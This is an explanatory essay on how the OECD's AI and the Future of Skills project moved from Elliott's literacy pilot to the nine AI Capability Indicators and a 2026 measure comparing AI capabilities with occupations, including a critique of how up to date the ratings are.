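Elliott's 62% and the estimates that 47%, 14% or 9% of jobs are at high risk of automation measure different things. Frey and Osborne, whose figure for the United States was 47%, began with three kinds of task that they thought were still hard for machines. The OECD describes these as perceiving and handling things in untidy surroundings, creative work, and social tasks such as persuasion. Frey and Osborne gave occupations with few such tasks a high probability of automation.

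The lower figures come from looking at individual jobs, since two people with the same job title may do different things. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn estimated 9% for 21 OECD countries and economies. Nedelkoska and Quintini, in *Automation, skills use and training*, estimated 14% for 32 countries and economies, using the same Survey of Adult Skills as Elliott. According to the OECD note, another 34% of workers in their study faced major changes in their tasks.

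A worker can therefore belong to Elliott's 62% and still have a job at low risk of automation. A nurse who reads at Level 3 and consults patients' notes every day uses literacy at a level computers were close to reproducing. But nursing also involves handling and calming patients, which would lower its estimated risk. The job estimates take account of such tasks, while Elliott's figure covers only reading, arithmetic and computer use.

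One weakness of the job estimates is that they depend on a judgement about which tasks will remain hard for machines. Elliott doubted that people's advantage over computers in social skills was as great as many forecasters assumed. He wrote that computers could already recognise faces and answer direct requests, and that many people are bad at delicate negotiations or winning over angry customers. If computers' social skills were comparable to Level 1 literacy, most displaced workers could move into jobs that depended on dealing with people, but if they were comparable to Level 3, many of those workers would find the remaining jobs too difficult. In 2018 nobody had made the measurements needed to tell which was the case.

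## How the pilot led to the AI and the Future of Skills project

Nobody had measured social skills, or many other kinds of skill, in this way. In his 2017 report, Elliott covered three skills and called for an assessment of all the skills people use at work. In 2019 the Centre for Educational Research and Innovation, where he had carried out the pilot study, launched the AI and the Future of Skills (AIFS) project to develop such an assessment. Elliott leads the project, and the OECD describes his 2017 report as the groundwork for its design.

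In 2021 three members of the team, Révai, Staneva and Baret, set out the project's two questions: which human capabilities machines will still be unable to match in the coming decades, and what education and training would allow most people to develop some of those capabilities. The second question continues Elliott's argument about education. He had found little hope of getting most adults ahead of computers in literacy or numeracy, but a fuller list of skills might include some in which their prospects were better.

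The project was much larger than the pilot. The OECD planned six years of work, and the German labour ministry supported it with a grant. The OECD (2025) later also acknowledged financial support from the European Union.

In his foreword to the OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1* (2021), Andreas Schleicher presented the project as a first step towards "a PISA for AI" and wrote that the pilot had shown that AI already "outperformed the majority of humans on basic information processing tasks". That claim goes further than the evidence, because no AI system had taken the test and the panel's central estimate for computers was Level 2, which about half of US adults exceed in literacy.

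### From one test to many

Révai and colleagues defended the pilot's method by comparing it with studies that rate whole occupations. To judge whether AI could do a job, a rater has to know both what AI can do and how the job is organised, and in their view no expert knows both. Frey and Osborne's raters worked from one-line descriptions of tasks in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, which give little idea of how hard the tasks are. In the pilot, Elliott asked computer scientists only about computers and got information about work from the survey's respondents. The OECD kept this division in its later plans for analysing jobs, even though the project moved away from rating test items.

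The team still had to decide which skills to cover and how to test them, so it held a two-day online meeting in October 2020. Psychologists presented taxonomies (systematic lists) of human skills and the tests that go with them, and computer scientists presented the benchmarks and competitions they use to evaluate AI. The 2021 volume collects their papers. Davis, Forbus and Graesser, the three pilot experts who had made forecasts for 2026, each contributed a chapter.

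The psychologists had different ideas about which tests to use. Patrick Kyllonen reviewed the standard classifications of cognitive abilities, such as reasoning and memory, and considered whether tests of these abilities could be used on machines. Phillip Ackerman thought the project should instead test the knowledge and skills that particular jobs require, drawing on licensing exams. Britta Rüschoff described German vocational exams as a possible source of such material, including practical assignments and technical drawings for trainee manufacturing technicians.

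An exam like that is much closer to a real job than a literacy question is. But there are hundreds of occupations, and a machine's good result on one exam might be a poor predictor of its results on others.

By this point the OECD also had reasons not to repeat the pilot with more tests made for people. The pilot's experts had raised objections, and the OECD noted that lists of human skills barely cover some of the things AI was learning to do, such as identifying languages and generating realistic images. Most AI systems of the time also performed only one narrow task. A system that passed a test of one skill might be unable to use that skill for anything else, whereas people who can read and recognise objects easily combine the two. The OECD therefore proposed to use tests made for machines alongside tests made for people, and to look at complex tasks as well as single abilities.

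The project tried several of these approaches and described them in a second volume in 2023. Experts rated AI on science questions from PISA and on practical tests used to certify workers. The OECD also commissioned researchers to find ways to select AI benchmarks and combine them into broader measures. According to the OECD, Elliott's team also ran the follow-up study of literacy and numeracy.

The experts in that study disagreed over numeracy, and AI researchers had doubts about human tests. Both were reasons to test AI systems directly wherever possible. A fixed human test also can't measure further improvement once AI can answer every question, as the 2021 panel expected it to do in literacy by 2026.

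### The AI Capability Indicators

On 3 June 2025 the OECD released nine AI Capability Indicators in beta form, expecting to revise them. Three concern seeing and acting in the physical world: vision, manipulation and robotic intelligence. The other six are language, social interaction, creativity, problem solving, critical thinking (together with metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking), and a combined scale for knowledge, learning and memory. Numeracy no longer has its own scale, and reading is now part of a much broader language scale.

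Each indicator has five levels. According to the OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*, Level 1 covers problems that AI has already solved, such as retrieving information with Google Search, while Level 5 means reproducing every aspect of the corresponding human ability. Moving up a level is supposed to mean doing something new, not just making fewer errors.

The indicators' levels are based on how difficult tasks are for AI, while the proficiency levels in the Survey of Adult Skills are based on how difficult items are for adults. Counting half-hidden bottles, a numeracy item that was easy for people but hard for computers, could therefore rank high on a scale for vision. This addresses one of the pilot's main problems, because the OECD no longer has to treat a computer's failure to recognize objects as a failure to do arithmetic.

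The OECD places AI at the highest level where it performs robustly and reliably. To choose the level, it looks first at published evidence, including benchmark results, competitions and analyses of particular systems. Experts judge whether a test measures the intended capability, and they estimate AI's performance where there is no adequate test. Benchmarks are most common for the middle levels. At the higher levels, which AI has mostly not reached, the OECD relies more on the experts, so its conclusions about what remains difficult for machines still depend mostly on their judgement.

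In language, for example, the OECD put large language models at Level 3, citing their fluent, human-like writing and vast knowledge (*From PISA to AI*). For Level 5, its *Policy use cases for the AI Capability Indicators* gives the example of a teacher who explains things clearly to a mixed class and adjusts feedback to pupils with different skills, cultural backgrounds and ways of learning. By this measure, AI was two levels below what a teacher needs.

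The OECD finalised that rating in November 2024 and left "reasoning models" such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1, which work through a problem at length before answering, for the next edition. The models that answered PISA questions almost without error in Sapenov and Savelka's test came out a year after the rating. The OECD's 2025 statement that AI was "still well behind humans across all scales" relied on evidence that was already old, and it is a poor guide to AI at the end of 2026.

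AI stood at Level 2 or 3 on every scale, but no single system achieved all those ratings. On creativity, systems like AlphaZero, Google's game-playing program, received the highest rating (Level 3) for finding solutions that surprise people. On problem solving, older systems that follow explicit rules were at Level 2, while language models were at Level 1 because they made things up and failed unpredictably. A job that needs both fluent language and reliable problem solving might therefore have been further from automation than the separate ratings suggest. Members of the follow-up panel had disagreed over much the same question, whether a collection of specialised programs counts as one system.

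### What the OECD kept from the pilot

Some of the pilot's experts stayed with the project. The OECD lists Forbus and Graesser among the people who developed the indicators, and Davis among those who reviewed them or gave advice.

The OECD also kept the comparison with people and gave a new argument for it. AI developers can quickly surpass a benchmark, but human abilities change little, so a scale that ends at full human ability should stay useful for longer. The OECD still wanted results that policy makers could understand. As an example of the results they usually get, it cites the score of 0.893 that OpenAI's o1 model achieved on the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Few people outside the field could tell from that score what work the model can do.

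Human tests now have a much smaller role. The OECD says that researchers have occasionally used PISA and the Survey of Adult Skills to evaluate AI, but that these tests are mainly valuable as inspiration for new AI tests. The questions are still good examples of tasks that matter in adult life, but the project had learned that a machine's score on them is hard to interpret.

The change also gave up data that Elliott's argument needed on how many adults reach each level. Most of the indicators lack this data. The OECD would have liked formal tests with comparable results for AI and people on every scale, but for many abilities no such tests exist. A policy maker can learn that language models reached Level 3, but not how many adults do better.

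The new scales are also less precise. The pilot's experts could disagree about the telephone question, but they were all looking at the same web page. A short description of a level leaves more room for interpretation, as did the one-line task descriptions that Révai and colleagues had criticised. Benchmarks limit this problem, but there are few formal tests of social interaction and creativity.

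In late 2024, 25 peer reviewers examined the indicators, some assessing the whole framework and others the scales in their own fields. The OECD discusses the limitations that emerged from the review but does not attribute them to individual reviewers. Some capabilities overlap, the use of benchmarks is inconsistent across scales, and the framework needs a way to account for groups of AI systems working together.

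The most serious problem is that some scales compare AI with average people and others with experts. Falling two levels short of an average person is a bigger failing than falling two levels short of an expert, so ratings on different scales are hard to compare. This matters a great deal when the OECD combines the ratings to describe a job.

### Comparing the indicators with occupations

*The OECD AI exposure measure*, which the OECD published on 26 May 2026, describes a measure that compares AI's capabilities with each occupation's requirements on all nine scales and expresses the difference as an "AI Capability Gap index" (OECD, 2026). The OECD describes an occupation as more exposed when the gap is small, meaning that AI is close to having the capabilities the occupation requires.

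The OECD had outlined a way to do this in 2025. People who know the jobs would rate the level that a sample of occupations and tasks requires on each scale, and the OECD would use AI and statistical methods to extend their ratings to the rest of O*NET, which covers about 900 occupations. In the teacher example, the OECD tentatively judged that adapting lessons to pupils' needs requires Level 5 in language and social interaction and Level 4 in problem solving. AI, at Level 3 in language and Level 2 in problem solving, falls two levels short on both.

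That plan resembles Frey and Osborne's method, which also started with a sample of occupations and extended the results statistically. But Frey and Osborne's experts had to judge AI and the job together, whereas under the OECD's plan the job experts would judge only the job, a separation Révai and colleagues had insisted on.

The main result is that AI is closest to occupations built around routine information processing and administration, and furthest from those that require judgement in context, understanding other people, complex decisions and responsibility. Office and administrative support has the smallest total gap, followed by production, food preparation and serving, and sales, according to Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities*. InvestmentNews' *OECD maps AI’s biggest job risks* (2026) lists billing clerks, file clerks and data entry keyers among the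 occupations with the smallest gaps.

Readers of the 2017 report would expect the result for office work, but the pilot could have provided very little information about cooks or production workers. The new measure covers physical jobs too because its indicators include physical abilities. It also starts from what an occupation requires, whereas Elliott used workers' own proficiency.

Some of the old difficulties return, however. A measure for whole occupations can't show how jobs with the same title differ, which is why two earlier OECD-supported studies turned to individual jobs. A small total gap can also hide an important obstacle. For example, food preparation may make modest demands on most of the nine scales, but a robot that can't handle the food can't do the job.

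The OECD says the measure doesn't predict automation or job losses, because these also depend on things like cost, regulation and whether employers adopt the technology. Elliott had expressed the same reservation about his own figures. InvestmentNews therefore overstated the results when it described them as identifying the workers at most immediate risk of displacement.

### Are the ratings up to date?

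The project has run behind its original schedule, which matters more because AI changes quickly. In 2021 the team expected to assess the full range of capabilities in 2022 and 2023 and to analyse the implications for work and education in 2024. The indicators appeared in 2025 and the occupational measure in 2026.

The OECD planned to make its first regular update at the beginning of 2026. It also planned to launch a panel of AI experts that year and survey them every month, in a format modeled on the University of Chicago's surveys of economists. The survey would cover capabilities that lack good public benchmarks. For these, the OECD would return to the pilot's method of asking experts, but with short monthly surveys instead of a single meeting.

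In early 2026 the indicators were still in beta, and Elliott's team used the OECD's *Call for evidence, connections and collaboration opportunities* to ask for benchmarks and evaluations that would help update them. By June the occupational measure was the newest publication on the project's page, the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills*, which listed neither updated ratings nor an expert survey.

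Unless the OECD revised the ratings without announcing it, the gaps it published in May 2026 compare occupations with the AI of November 2024. Clerical work would probably still look highly exposed after an update. The gaps for jobs that depend on harder reasoning are more doubtful, because the ratings left out the reasoning models that have improved most at it.
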